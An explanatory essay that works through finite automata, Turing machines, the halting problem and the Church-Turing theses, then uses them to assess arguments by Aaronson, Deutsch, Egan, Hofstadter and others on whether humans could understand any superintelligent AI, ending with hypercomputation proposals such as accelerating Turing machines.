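# Is there a ceiling on computational power? Turing universality, the step up from finite automata, and superintelligence

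## Finite automata, Turing machines and the Church-Turing thesis

Turing machines can solve problems that finite automata cannot. Does some further kind of machine stand above Turing machines in the same way?

Finite automata and Turing machines come from computability theory, the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve. A finite automaton is a very simple model of a computer with a fixed, finite memory. A Turing machine has as much memory as the job needs and is the standard model of what an ordinary computer can do. The British mathematician Alan Turing introduced it in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936).

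Students usually learn about these machines in order of increasing power. Ian Finlayson's *Church-Turing Thesis*, a set of teaching notes, says that nothing is more powerful than a Turing machine. This claim matters outside mathematics because people have drawn conclusions about minds from it. In 2008, for example, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that no artificial mind would be to humans as humans are to dogs. But a limit on which functions machines can compute doesn't by itself establish a limit on which minds can understand which others. The claim that nothing is more powerful than a Turing machine also combines proved theorems with unproved claims.

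### Finite automata

A finite automaton reads a string (a finite sequence of symbols) one symbol at a time, from left to right. It has a fixed, finite number of states and no other memory. For each state and each symbol, its rules give the next state. The machine begins in a start state, and its designer marks some states as accepting. It accepts the string if it is in an accepting state when the string ends, and rejects it otherwise. An automaton recognises a set of strings if it accepts every string in the set and rejects all others. For example, an automaton with two states can recognise the strings with an even number of a's, since each a can switch it to the other state.

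The next example is the set of strings ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, with n a's followed by n b's for every n from 1 upwards. One attempt to recognise them uses three states, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Each a moves the machine up one state, with 2 leading back to 0, and each b moves it down one, with 0 leading back to 2. The machine starts in 0 and accepts if it ends there. The string aabb takes it through 1, 2, 1 and 0, so it correctly accepts. But aaaab takes it through 1, 2, 0, 1 and 0, so it wrongly accepts that string too.

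No other choice of rules would fix this. If any three-state automaton reads the strings a, aa, aaa and aaaa separately, at least two of them must leave it in the same state, because there are more strings than states (the pigeonhole principle). The state is the automaton's only record of what it has read, so it must treat those two strings alike from then on. If they are aa and aaaa, for example, and bb is added to each, the automaton either accepts both aabb and aaaabb or rejects both, so it gets one of them wrong.

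The argument works for any number of states k. Of the k + 1 strings made of 1 to k + 1 a's, two must lead to the same state. If these have i and j a's, with i smaller than j, adding i b's to each gives one string in the set and one outside it. The machine either accepts both or rejects both, so it gets one wrong, and adding states only moves the failure to longer strings.

### From a stack to a tape

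The simplest fix is to add a stack, a pile of symbols that can grow without limit, though the machine can read, add or remove only the top one. A finite automaton with one stack is called a pushdown automaton. To recognise n a's followed by n b's, it puts a marker on the stack for each a and removes one for each b, and it accepts if the markers run out exactly as the string ends. Its states handle the other checks, such as rejecting any a that comes after a b, and the same few states work for every n.

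Pushdown automata have a ceiling of their own. No such machine recognises the strings made of n a's, then n b's, then n c's. The difficulty is easy to see in the method just described, because checking the b's uses up the markers, and no record of n remains for the c's. (The full proof has to exclude every other way of using the stack as well.)

A Turing machine has a more flexible memory than a pushdown automaton. It has a finite control, which is a fixed set of states and rules, and a tape that can grow without limit. The tape is divided into squares, each of which holds one symbol or is blank, and the machine scans one square at a time. Its current state and the scanned symbol determine which symbol it writes, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. The machine can therefore return to any part of its memory and change it, whereas a pushdown automaton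 can reach a stored symbol only by removing everything above it.

The table below gives a complete Turing machine that recognizes strings of n a's followed by n b's. The machine starts in state 1 on the leftmost symbol. It crosses off one a by writing X, crosses off one b by writing Y, and returns for the next pair. A dash means the machine stops and rejects.

| State | On a | On b | On X | On Y | On blank |
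|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: take the next a | write X, go right, enter 2 | – | – | go right, enter 4 | – |
| 2: find a b to match | go right | write Y, go left, enter 3 | – | go right | – |
| 3: return | go left | – | go right, enter 1 | go left | – |
| 4: check the rest | – | – | – | go right | accept |

On aabb the tape changes to Xabb, then XaYb, then XXYb, then XXYY. The machine finds no a left, moves past the Y's, reaches the blank and accepts. On aab it crosses off one pair and the second a, then looks for another b, reaches the blank instead and rejects. Four states are enough for strings of any length. Adding a third kind of mark extends the method to strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in that order, which a machine with a single stack cannot recognize.

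A real computer has a fixed amount of memory, so strictly it is a finite automaton with an enormous number of states. *Universality*, a chapter from an introductory computing course at Princeton University, treats the Turing machine as a model of programs rather than of hardware. A program works on inputs of any length, and if a computer runs short of memory, its owner can buy more. The whole advantage of Turing machines over finite automata depends on the idealised assumption that more memory is always available.

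### One machine that runs all the others

Each machine so far does a single job. Turing's paper also describes a universal machine, which can do the job of any other Turing machine by treating that machine's table of rules as data. Turing wrote each rule as a row of letters. The letter D followed by some number of A's stands for a state, D followed by some number of C's stands for a symbol (with D alone for a blank), and L, R or N stands for a move left, a move right or no move. The rule "in state 1, on a blank square, print 0, go right and enter state 2" becomes DADDCRDAA. Replacing each letter with a digit turns the table into a single whole number. A small machine that prints 010101 and so on forever can be written as a 47-digit number.

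The universal machine begins with such a description on its tape, together with a record of the described machine's starting position. It then repeats a cycle:

1. It marks the state and the scanned symbol in the latest record.
2. It goes through the rules one at a time, comparing each with the marked pair, until it finds the rule that applies.
3. It writes a new record at the end of the tape, showing the symbols, the position and the state that result from that rule, and prints any digit that the described machine would have printed.

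This is slow, but the universal machine's own table stays the same however large the machine it imitates. Programmers would call the universal machine an interpreter. It can also be small, and according to Princeton University, Marvin Minsky found one in 1962 with seven states and four symbols.

A system is Turing-complete if it can simulate any Turing machine, given enough time and memory. Building one universal Turing machine inside the system is enough to prove this. The requirements are modest. Ian Finlayson lists unlimited memory, unrestricted looping and some way to make decisions, and his examples of Turing-complete systems include PowerPoint and the card game Magic: The Gathering.

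### A problem that no Turing machine solves

A counting argument proves that Turing machines have limits. Every machine has a description number, so the machines can be listed as first, second, third and so on. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no such list can cover all the real numbers, so there are real numbers whose digits no Turing machine can write out. Counting does not produce an example that anyone would have wanted to compute. The usual example of a useful problem that no Turing machine can solve is the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program ever stops on that input. Running the program does not solve the problem in general, because a program that is still running after a million steps may stop at the next step or never.

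Suppose that some Turing machine H solved the halting problem, so that for any program and any input, H stops and correctly answers whether the program would stop on that input. We could then use H to build another machine, D, which takes the text of a program as its input. D first runs H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. If the answer is yes, D goes into an endless loop, and if the answer is no, D stops. If D stops when given its own text, H must have answered that it would not. If D runs forever, H must have answered that it would stop. H is wrong in both cases. Since the rest of D is routine to build, H cannot exist.

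The unsolvability of the halting problem does not depend on the details of Turing machines. *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem* (Boyer and Moore, 1982) describes a proof that uses the programming language LISP instead. Boyer and Moore guided a computer program to the proof by supplying definitions and intermediate steps.

The theorem is not quite in Turing's 1936 paper, although textbooks usually credit it to that paper. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) points out that the paper lacks the name, the modern statement and the usual proof, and that Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number. Lucas (2021), in *The origins of the halting problem*, supports the view that the problem first appeared, under that name, in a 1958 book by the logician Martin Davis.

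Turing's own question was whether a machine could test the description of any other machine and determine whether it would print digits forever or eventually stop printing them. He knew a short proof by contradiction that no machine could do this, but thought it might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong", so he gave a longer one. It supposes that the tester exists and combines it with the universal machine to make a new machine that tests each whole number in order. Whenever the new machine finds the description of a machine that prints forever, it works out some of that machine's digits and copies one, taking the first digit from the first such machine, the second digit from the second, and so on. Every stage ends, so the new machine itself prints forever. But it eventually reaches its own description number, and must then copy a digit of its own output that it has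 not yet produced. The only way to find that digit is to carry out the step it is already on, so it gets stuck, which contradicts the finding that it prints forever.

Turing then showed that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether that machine ever prints a 0. The halting theorem follows easily. Any machine can be altered so that it stops if it is about to print a 0 and otherwise runs forever. A solution to the halting problem could be applied to the altered machine to determine whether the original ever prints a 0, which Turing had shown to be impossible in general. It is therefore fair to credit him with the substance of the theorem, even if the wording came later.

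The theorem applies only to Turing machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997, revised 2023) stresses that nothing Turing proved rules out another kind of machine that solves the halting problem for Turing machines. Mathematicians can easily define such machines. An oracle machine is a Turing machine that can also get the correct answer, in a single step, to any instance of some problem it could not solve alone. With an oracle for the halting problem, it can compute functions that no Turing machine can, although Princeton University notes that nobody has any idea how to build one.

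### What Church and Turing claimed

In 1936 the word "computer" meant a person. Businesses and governments employed thousands of people to do long calculations by rote, and Turing modelled his machine on them. He began by comparing the machine to "a man in the process of computing a real number", and he allowed it only finitely many states because human memory is limited.

Turing needed a model of rote work because of the *Entscheidungsproblem*, German for "decision problem". In 1928 the mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had called it the main problem of mathematical logic. They wanted a method for deciding whether any given formula of a basic system of logic is provable in that system. Although someone could present such a method without defining "method" in general, proving that none exists requires a precise definition.

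Logicians call the informal idea an effective method, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it four conditions. The method consists of a finite number of exact instructions. If carried out without error, it produces the result in a finite number of steps. A human could carry it out, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil. It requires no insight or ingenuity from that person. Long multiplication qualifies, and a procedure can qualify even if it would take longer than the age of the universe, because the conditions set no limit on time or paper.

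The American logician Alonzo Church (1936), in *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory*, identified the functions that people can calculate in this way with a class he defined exactly using the lambda calculus, a system of repeated substitutions. Church (1936), in *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem*, then used that definition to show that the decision problem has no solution. Turing independently reached the same conclusion using his machines, and he also proved that the two definitions define the same functions.

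The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever a person can calculate by following a fixed method. The converse is easy to show, because a person can work through a Turing machine's table by hand. The thesis has an unusual standing because it links an exact notion to an informal one. The logician Emil Post complained at the time that Church had disguised a "working hypothesis" as a definition. Turing acknowledged that every argument for the claim must ultimately rest on intuition, and he later placed a closely related claim between a theorem and a definition.

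The equivalence of the lambda calculus and Turing machines is a theorem, separate from the Church-Turing thesis, though the two are easy to confuse. Ian Finlayson, for instance, calls the equivalence itself the "Church-Turing thesis". The theorem doesn't prove the thesis, because two definitions could agree and still both leave out something that a person can calculate.

### The physical and extended theses

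The original thesis concerned human computation, but people now use its name for many others, as Copeland and Shagrir observe in *The Church-Turing Thesis*. The extension most relevant to whether anything can outdo a Turing machine is the physical Church-Turing thesis, the claim that no physical device can compute more than a Turing machine can. This claim is stronger because a clerk with a pencil is only one kind of physical system. Another device might exploit a natural process to compute a function that no clerk could compute by following rules. Turing's student Robin Gandy was perhaps the first to separate the two claims explicitly, in 1980. In 1985 the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram each proposed a broader version, in which a universal computer can simulate any physical system, including those not built to calculate.

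Introductions to the subject still conflate the two claims. In *Church-Turing thesis*, Sevilla Molina and Rogstad state the thesis in terms of "effectively computable" functions, then explain the phrase as "computable by physical means". Princeton University, however, does distinguish the claims, saying that the thesis first concerned mechanical procedures and that later writers extended it to all physical processes people could harness.

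The extended Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can simulate any reasonable computer with only polynomial slowdown. In the computer scientist Andrew Yao's 2003 formulation, if a device needs T(n) steps for an input of size n, a Turing machine needs at most T(n) raised to some fixed power k. For example, if a device takes n steps and k is 3, then for an input of size 100 the device takes 100 steps and the Turing machine takes at most a million. The thesis rules out the possibility that the Turing machine's steps for this device's task must double with each unit of input, which would require more than 10^30 steps for an input of size 100. A common variant allows the Turing machine to make random choices.

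The evidence for each of these three claims is different. Support for the original thesis comes from analysing what a person does when calculating by rule, and from the agreement between many separate attempts to define such calculation. The physical thesis depends on the laws of nature, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question. The extended thesis is also empirical, and quantum computers are the serious threat to it. They can't compute any function that a Turing machine can't, but they may compute some functions so much faster that the Turing machine's running time isn't bounded by any fixed power of theirs. If they do, the extended thesis is false, but the other two are unaffected. A hypercomputer, meaning a device that computes something no Turing machine can, would refute both the physical and the extended theses, but not the original thesis, which is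 about what people can calculate with pencil and paper.

The artificial intelligence pioneer Allen Newell wrote in 1980 that the many equivalent definitions from Church, Turing, Post and others described the most general class of machines possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this arguably a fallacy, and the criticism is sound. Those definitions were attempts to capture what a person can do by rote, so their agreement has no bearing on what a physical device might do. Someone who holds that no machine can outdo a Turing machine needs the physical thesis, and has to argue for it from physics.

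## The view that the ladder ends and humans have reached its top

Some writers accept the physical Church-Turing thesis and also hold that human minds have already reached the level of Turing machines. They conclude that no possible mind would be beyond our understanding. On this view, an artificial mind could be far faster than a human and know far more, but a patient enough human could still follow its thinking.

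### Aaronson's argument of 2008

Scott Aaronson (2008) gave a short version of the argument in his blog post *The Singularity Is Far*. He was responding to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted a singularity by about 2045, in which technology would let people upload their brains to computers and live forever. Most of the post is about timing. Aaronson thought a singularity was compatible with the known laws of physics, but guessed that human-level AI was many centuries or even millennia away.

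The one idea he had "real trouble with" was that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. He compared it to expecting models of computation as far above Turing machines as Turing machines are above finite automata. That expectation seems just as natural, but he wrote that it is mistaken, because past a certain threshold every machine can simulate every other, though some do it slowly. He inferred that a superhuman mind's advantage would be speed. If future beings thought ten thousand times as fast as we do, we could still understand their history by playing it "in extreme slow motion", taking about fourteen months to go through an hour of their thinking.

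Aaronson fits all this into one paragraph and leaves several steps unstated. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Past a certain threshold, every computer can simulate every other, given enough time and memory.
2. No physical device can compute anything that these computers cannot.
3. An AI is a physical device, so any computer past the threshold could simulate it.
4. Humans are past the threshold.
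5. So a human could simulate any AI, however slowly.
6. Anyone who can simulate a mind can understand it, given enough time.
7. So a human could understand any AI, given enough time.

Steps 1 to 5 are about which functions machines and people can compute. Step 1 follows from the existence of universal machines, and step 2 is the physical Church-Turing thesis. Step 4 is easy to accept if it means only that a person with pencil and paper can work through a Turing machine's table by hand. The person needs the paper because a brain on its own, like a laptop, is strictly a finite automaton. Anna Salamon, a researcher on AI risk, nevertheless challenged Aaronson over where humans stand.

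Step 6, which Aaronson neither states nor defends in the post, moves the argument from machines to minds. It is much less secure than the earlier steps. A clerk who had never heard of chess could carry out a chess program's instructions by hand and produce excellent moves. He would have simulated the program perfectly but might still not know he was playing a game.

A more modest reading of the post does without step 6. People expect incomprehensible minds partly because it seems natural that any ladder should have further rungs. That expectation is wrong for computation, so it is a poor reason on its own to believe in minds as far above ours as we are above dogs. This version of the argument is sound, but it leaves open whether such minds are possible.

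One of Aaronson's replies to readers shows that he meant something stronger. They were discussing the Doomsday argument, which treats each of us as a random member of the group of all people who will ever live. If trillions of people were still to come, it would be surprising for us to be among the earliest, so the argument concludes that humanity's future is probably short. One way to avoid that conclusion is to count the beings of a post-singularity future as members of some other group. Aaronson accepted that they might think a million times faster than he did, but "because of the Church-Turing Thesis" he found it hard to regard them as a different kind of being. However, a thesis about calculation by fixed rules can't by itself settle which minds are of the same kind.

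### The constant k

Aaronson later made the claim more precise. In May 2012 Alexander Kruel, a reader of his blog, asked him how likely it was that an AI could rapidly improve itself to a vastly superhuman level. Aaronson replied on 26 May in the comments under the post *Enough with Bell's Theorem. New topic*, which seems to be where he first published his conjecture. He proposed that for every AI that can exist in the physical world, there is a constant k such that a reasonably intelligent human could understand the AI perfectly well if it were slowed down by a factor of k. He added that k might be something like 10^20, which would stretch one second of the AI's thought over about three trillion years. He called the conjecture a "strong guess" and said that it rested essentially on the Church-Turing thesis.

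Aaronson conjectured that each AI has its own k, not that a single k is large enough for all of them. A more advanced AI could always need a larger k, so the conjecture sets no limit on how far machines might outpace us.

In the same reply, he said he saw no barrier in the theory of computation to an AI that makes itself smarter, since even simple programs can rewrite themselves or simulate much more complicated programs. The only limits he could identify came from physics. Current theories suggest that no AI could ever have more than about 10^122 qubits (units of quantum information), but he knew of no fundamental reason why an AI couldn't keep upgrading its hardware towards the physical limits long after it had "left humans in the dust". Someone can therefore accept the conjecture and still expect AI to make human thought irrelevant in practice.

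Aaronson's conjecture is about understanding an AI, which is more than simulating it. If "understand" only meant "simulate", the conjecture would be nearly certain, given the physical thesis. A physical AI has a finite memory, so a person simulating it on paper would need at most some fixed amount of work for each step, and that amount determines a suitable k. (The person would also need more paper and a longer life than any human has.) Slowing the AI down gives a human more time to examine each step, but doesn't guarantee that they could understand what the steps do together.

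One point in Aaronson's favour is that the conjecture requires a human only to understand the AI's ideas, which is usually much easier than coming up with them. A good student can learn in a week a proof that took a mathematician ten years to find. So an AI might be able to explain its discoveries to us even if we could never have made them ourselves. It is uncertain how far this extends to AI, because the student and the mathematician have the same kind of brain and share most of their concepts.

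### Deutsch's universal explainers

In his 2012 reply, Aaronson named the physicist David Deutsch as an ally. Deutsch had reached a similar conclusion in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), but he relied on a claim about explanation as well as facts about computers. He was responding to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that some aspects of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's.

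*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a post on an internet forum, quotes his answer to Rees. Deutsch asked what "capacity" means. If it means speed and memory, he argued, we can make up for what we lack with computers, as people have long done with pencil and paper, because our brains and computers can already perform every computation. If it means an inability that no computer could fix, Deutsch thought Rees's claim amounted to saying that the world cannot be explained. He called this "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". He wrote that if we were willing to believe in a realm that only superhumans could explain, we need never have given up the Greek myth that explained winter by the goddess Persephone's yearly stay in the underworld.

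Deutsch's answer about speed and memory is fairly persuasive, but his answer about deeper inability isn't. Something that aliens could explain and we couldn't would still have an explanation. In Rees's example, chimpanzees can't learn quantum theory, but that doesn't make it supernatural. Deutsch can reply that humans, unlike chimpanzees, can understand anything that can be explained, but this is exactly what Rees was questioning. The evidence for it is also hard to assess because, as one commenter on the forum post pointed out, if there were something humans couldn't think of, we wouldn't be able to think of it.

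Deutsch is right that "this is beyond human understanding" is a bad explanation of anything. It fits every failure to explain something equally well, and people have said it about many things that scientists later explained. This gives researchers a good reason never to assume that they have reached a limit, but it doesn't show that no limit exists.

Deutsch uses the term "explanatory universality" for the capacity to understand anything that can be explained, which requires more than Turing-completeness. An ordinary laptop is Turing-complete, given unlimited memory, but it doesn't explain anything. In the book, Deutsch guessed that any true AI would be a person, meaning "a general-purpose explainer". He also wrote that chatbots could become much better at imitating people without coming any closer to being general-purpose explainers. In his view, a universal computer also needs the right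 program to understand things, and he admitted that we have little explanation of how the human program works.

The distinction protects Deutsch from an objection that damages Aaronson's argument. One commenter on the forum post wrote that, with an infinite notebook and unlimited time, he could probably work out a value of the Ackermann function, whose values quickly become too large to write down, but that this would have little to do with understanding the result. Another imagined teaching group theory to his kindergarten self, who could have learned to manipulate the symbols but would have had "no idea why he'd be doing any of it". Deutsch can accept both examples because he doesn't equate understanding with computing, but they are a problem for Aaronson's argument, which depends on step 6.

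But while mathematicians have exact definitions of computational universality and proofs about which machines have it, nobody has a comparable definition of explanatory universality or a proof that humans have it. Deutsch thought that humans had acquired the ability to explain, along with attributes such as consciousness, in a single jump, but he called it "conceivable" that there are other levels of universality and said that he only "tentatively" assumed otherwise.

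If he is right, the difference between a human and a superintelligence is one of quantity. One reader of the book, in a passage printed in Haggstrom (2022), inferred that an AI with a processor a thousand times as powerful as a human brain would be very roughly as good as a thousand people. That could still transform science, but a large university already has the same kind of advantage over a single scholar.

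### Egan, Hofstadter and Wolfram

The Australian science-fiction writer Greg Egan's view is closest to Aaronson's. Russell Blackford interviewed him in 2008 for the magazine *Aurealis* and published an extract on his blog as *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009). When Blackford asked about the blows that science has dealt to human pride since Copernicus, Egan said he thought this process had a limit, because humans have crossed a threshold that puts us on an equal footing with any other being capable of abstract reasoning.

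Egan explained the threshold by comparing two of his computers. His 1988 Amiga 500 could be programmed to do anything his 2008 iMac did except respond to outside events in real time, as long as he was willing to swap floppy disks all day. He suspected that "something broadly similar" is true of minds. He thought billion-year-old aliens would have a great deal to tell us, but that with enough patience and "a very large notebook" we could come to grips with all of it.

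Egan offered this as a suspicion, and his example supports only part of it. The two computers show that a small, slow machine can do the same calculations as a large, fast one, but not that a notebook can do the work of a larger mind. Harald Striepe, a reader of Blackford's blog, objected that understanding something complex requires holding many of its parts in mind at once. A notebook stores the parts, but its owner can only think about a few of them at a time. People partly get around this by grouping many details under a single concept, as a chess player sees a familiar formation instead of six separate pieces. No one knows whether grouping would work for every idea an alien might have.

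Neither Egan's analogy nor Aaronson's post explains why humans are past the threshold and dogs aren't. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed an answer in *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), a book about consciousness and the self. He uses "symbol" for a brain structure that a particular concept can activate. His example, repeated in Numéro Cinq (2010), is an Eiffel Tower symbol that becomes active whenever you see the tower or think of it. Stephen Cass, reviewing the book for IEEE Spectrum, explains that Hofstadter thinks a mosquito probably has no self-awareness because it lacks the brainpower to represent the world in symbols, while a dog has some self-awareness but is still far below the human threshold. According to Physics Today's review, Hofstadter thinks the essential difference is that the human system of symbols is universal, meaning that a human brain can simulate any pattern,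 including the activity of its own symbols.

This places the threshold between dogs and people, but the support for it is thin. *Going loopy over consciousness*, a review in Physics World, describes Hofstadter's arguments for his analogies as "sometimes compelling but often absent". Hofstadter was also trying to explain why humans have selves. He could be right about that even if some minds are too complex for us to understand, because a brain that can represent any kind of pattern may still be too small to represent a particular one.

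Hofstadter reserves universality for humans, whereas Stephen Wolfram finds it almost everywhere. His Principle of Computational Equivalence, from *A New Kind of Science* (2002), is that almost every process whose behaviour isn't obviously simple performs computations of the same sophistication. His best evidence is rule 110, a system in which each cell in a row is black or white and its next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Matthew Cook, who had worked as Wolfram's assistant, proved that this system is Turing-complete, but the general principle remains unproved.

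If Wolfram's principle is true, then a brain, a storm and a superintelligent computer are all on the same level, and there is nothing above them. That ceiling is as strong as Aaronson's argument needs. But Wolfram argues that when a system's computations are as sophisticated as ours, often the only way to find out what it will do is to watch it or simulate it step by step. He calls this computational irreducibility, and so he doesn't conclude that we can understand everything on our level. His principle also makes it hard to infer understanding from universality, because Rule 110 is as universal as any computer and doesn't understand anything.

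### Later statements by Aaronson and Hofstadter

By 2022 Aaronson was defending the idea of superintelligence against the psychologist Steven Pinker, who considered it incoherent. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) asked readers to imagine an AI that said whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thought a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. Many such AIs, modelled on different thinkers and working together, would run rings around us, "not exactly as we do around chimpanzees, but not exactly unlike it either".

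This is a change of tone from 2008, when Aaronson singled out the comparison with dogs as the idea he couldn't accept. But the example is consistent with his older argument, because a sped-up Einstein differs from Einstein only in speed, and we could follow him in slow motion.

Pinker answered that progress depends on knowing where to look, not on speed. The number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a search that runs a thousand times faster hardly gets any further. Aaronson replied that the simulated Einstein would have Einstein's talent for knowing where to look as well as the extra speed.

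The following month, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson wrote that by superintelligence he didn't mean "mere memory or calculation speed" but something that would surpass the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding and insight as von Neumann surpassed an average person. He saw no reason why the human brain should be anywhere near the physical limit, since the width of the birth canal and the supply of energy had restricted its size, and evolution had not designed it for algebraic number theory. He repeated to the podcast host Daniel Filan (2023) that there was no reason to think the brain is the limit of intelligence, and said that the arrival of much more intelligent beings would be an enormous event for us, as our own arrival was for other animals.

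These statements don't contradict the 2012 conjecture, but they make it harder to interpret. In 2008 Aaronson treated speed as the only advantage a superhuman mind would have, so k could be the ratio between its speed and ours. If insight is a separate advantage, slowing the AI down isn't enough. Hearing one of von Neumann's proofs read at a hundredth of the speed won't much help someone who can't follow it. He needs the missing steps filled in, and perhaps several years of study first. The conjecture can still be true if k leaves enough time for this, but it then depends on whether study can always make up for a lack of insight, and the Church-Turing thesis has no bearing on that.

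Aaronson has changed his mind about timing. In 2008 he thought human-level AI was probably at least centuries away. In February 2024 he wrote in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI* that, as late as 2019, he had not expected systems like the current chatbots to exist by 2024. The argument about the ceiling doesn't depend on the timing.

Hofstadter now expects something close to the opposite of what Aaronson argued in 2008. In an interview transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI* (2023), he said that AI might soon be as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. He said he felt inferior to systems with perhaps a million or a billion times his knowledge and a billion times his speed. Egan thought we could overcome those advantages with patience and a large notebook. Hofstadter may have given up the idea that human thought is universal,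 but more likely he never took it to mean that we could understand every other mind.

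## The view that machines stronger than Turing's are possible

The argument that a human could follow any AI depends on the physical Church-Turing thesis, the claim that no physical device can compute more than a Turing machine. Some philosophers, mathematicians and physicists think this claim may be false. Several have described hypercomputers, devices that would compute something no Turing machine can. These devices are usually meant to solve the halting problem.

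Running a program can show that it stops, but never that it runs forever. A hypercomputer therefore has to complete an infinite search in a finite time or contain the answers from the start.

### Copeland's reading of Turing

The philosopher Jack Copeland is the best-known defender of hypercomputation, a word that he and Diane Proudfoot introduced in 1999. He argues that Turing's thesis was about human clerks working by rote, so it leaves open what other machines could do. The stronger claim, which he calls the "maximality thesis", is that a Turing machine can compute every function that any machine can generate from a finite input and a finite program (Müller 2011, *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*). Copeland considers this false of machines in general, because mathematicians can easily describe imaginary machines that do more. He considers it an open question whether it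 is true of machines in the actual world.

Müller disputes the history. Calculating machines had existed for centuries by 1936, and Turing wrote near the beginning of his paper that a number is computable if a machine can write down its decimal. In a 1947 lecture, Turing said he had concluded that a "rule of thumb" process and a "machine process" were the same thing. The logician Martin Davis took the same side in a mailing-list post on the physical thesis (Davis 2004), where he pointed out that Church, reviewing Turing's paper, had described computable sequences in terms of what a computing machine could write.

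The historical evidence is mixed, but Copeland's main point doesn't depend on it. Even if Turing meant his thesis to cover every machine, he proved nothing about what physics allows. But the lack of a proof that hypercomputers are impossible is no evidence that anyone could build one.

Copeland also appeals to oracle machines, which Turing described in his doctoral thesis. In a 1999 article for *Scientific American*, Copeland and Proudfoot presented oracle machines as one of Turing's forgotten ideas and suggested how a physical oracle might work. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges objected on his website that Turing never proposed anything like their "impossible contraption". Hodges seems to be right about Turing's intentions. Even the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann, who thinks machines stronger than Turing's are possible, says Turing used oracles only as a tool for mathematical proofs.

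Theorists are still developing the idea. *Turing or Cantor* (2026) extends oracle machines to cover the whole class of models stronger than Turing's. It argues that computer science would be an exception among the sciences if the Turing machine were the complete and final model of computation, since attempts at a complete theory in physics, mathematics and philosophy have failed. This is a weak reason to expect stronger machines. The claim that nothing computes more than a Turing machine is a claim about a limit, not a theory of everything, and some limits in science, such as the speed of light, have held up very well.

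The same paper proposes measuring how unsolvable a problem is by how many of its instances are undecidable. Such a measure can only be relative to a particular method. For any single program, either a trivial machine that always answers yes or one that always answers no will answer the halting question correctly. The difficulty is finding one method that works for every program.

### The accelerating machine

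The simplest proposal is a Turing machine that keeps speeding up. Its first step takes one second, its second half a second, its third a quarter, and so on. These times add up to two seconds, by which point the machine has carried out infinitely many steps. According to Müller, the mathematician Hermann Weyl proposed the idea in 1927. Copeland calls the machine an accelerating Turing machine, and others call it a Zeno machine, after the Greek philosopher who argued that a runner must complete infinitely many stages to finish a race.

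To settle a halting question, the machine needs a lamp that is off at the start. The machine runs the program in question and turns the lamp on if the program stops. After two seconds, the lamp is on if the program stopped and off if it never stops.

This doesn't contradict Turing's proof, which concerns machines that give their answer after a finite number of steps. The accelerating machine follows an ordinary table of rules, and at no step does it output that the program runs forever. Someone outside the machine has to look at the lamp after the two seconds are over to get the answer. Copeland distinguishes these two senses of computing a function and claims only the second for his machine.

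The main logical objection comes from a puzzle that the philosopher James Thomson published in 1954. Someone switches a lamp on and off infinitely many times within a finite period. Thomson argued that the lamp can't be on at the end, because each time it came on it went off again, and it can't be off for the same reason. Paul Benacerraf replied in 1962 that no contradiction follows. The description covers only the moments before the end, so it leaves the lamp's final state open.

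Müller uses Benacerraf's reply to argue against the accelerating machine. If the machine's steps imply nothing about its state at the end of the two seconds, it has no output. A rule could connect the steps with the output, such as that the display changes only when the machine changes it. But if a machine with this rule calculated the digits of pi and showed each one in place of the one before, Müller argues, the display would have to show the last digit of pi after two seconds, and pi has no last digit. So the machine either computes nothing or leads to a contradiction.

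Copeland agrees that it is logically impossible to add a second machine that reports whether the last digit of pi is odd or even, and that it is fair to ask what state an accelerating machine is in when it has finished. When asked where its scanner would be then, he answers "Nowhere". But he maintains that nobody has shown the machine that calculates pi to be inconsistent. Müller replies that a machine that necessarily has no output isn't a computer.

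Müller's argument is less convincing for halting questions, because there the lamp changes at most once. Its final state follows from a single rule, that a lamp stays as it is when nothing touches it. If the program stops, nothing touches the lamp after that step, so it stays on. If the program never stops, nothing touches the lamp, so it stays off. The pi display has no last change, so the rule doesn't determine its final state and produces no contradiction.

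Müller rejects this escape. He says that the lamp's being off counts as an output only if it is an effect of all the infinitely many steps, and he sees no way to allow this without also allowing the contradictory machines. But we often learn from something not happening. If a burglar alarm stays silent all night, its owner can conclude that it detected no one, without explaining how each quiet minute caused the silence. The accelerating machine therefore seems logically possible.

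The physical objection is much stronger. In the time allowed for the sixty-first step, light could travel only about the width of an atom. Every later step is shorter still, so the moving parts would have to keep shrinking or travel faster than light. Müller mentions a 2001 proposal by E. B. Davies for machines that shrink as they speed up, but it assumes a Newtonian universe, where matter can be divided without limit and has no maximum speed. Our universe isn't like that, and nobody has suggested how to build an accelerating machine in it.

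Mathematicians can study computations with infinitely many steps without asking how long each step takes, as Joel Hamkins and Andy Lewis did in *Infinite Time Turing Machines* (2000). Their machine runs through infinitely many steps like an ordinary Turing machine, then reaches a further stage called a limit stage. There it returns to the start of its tape and enters a special state. Each square whose symbol eventually settled keeps that symbol, and each square that kept switching between 0 and 1 forever gets a 1. The machine then continues computing and can pass through many more limit stages.

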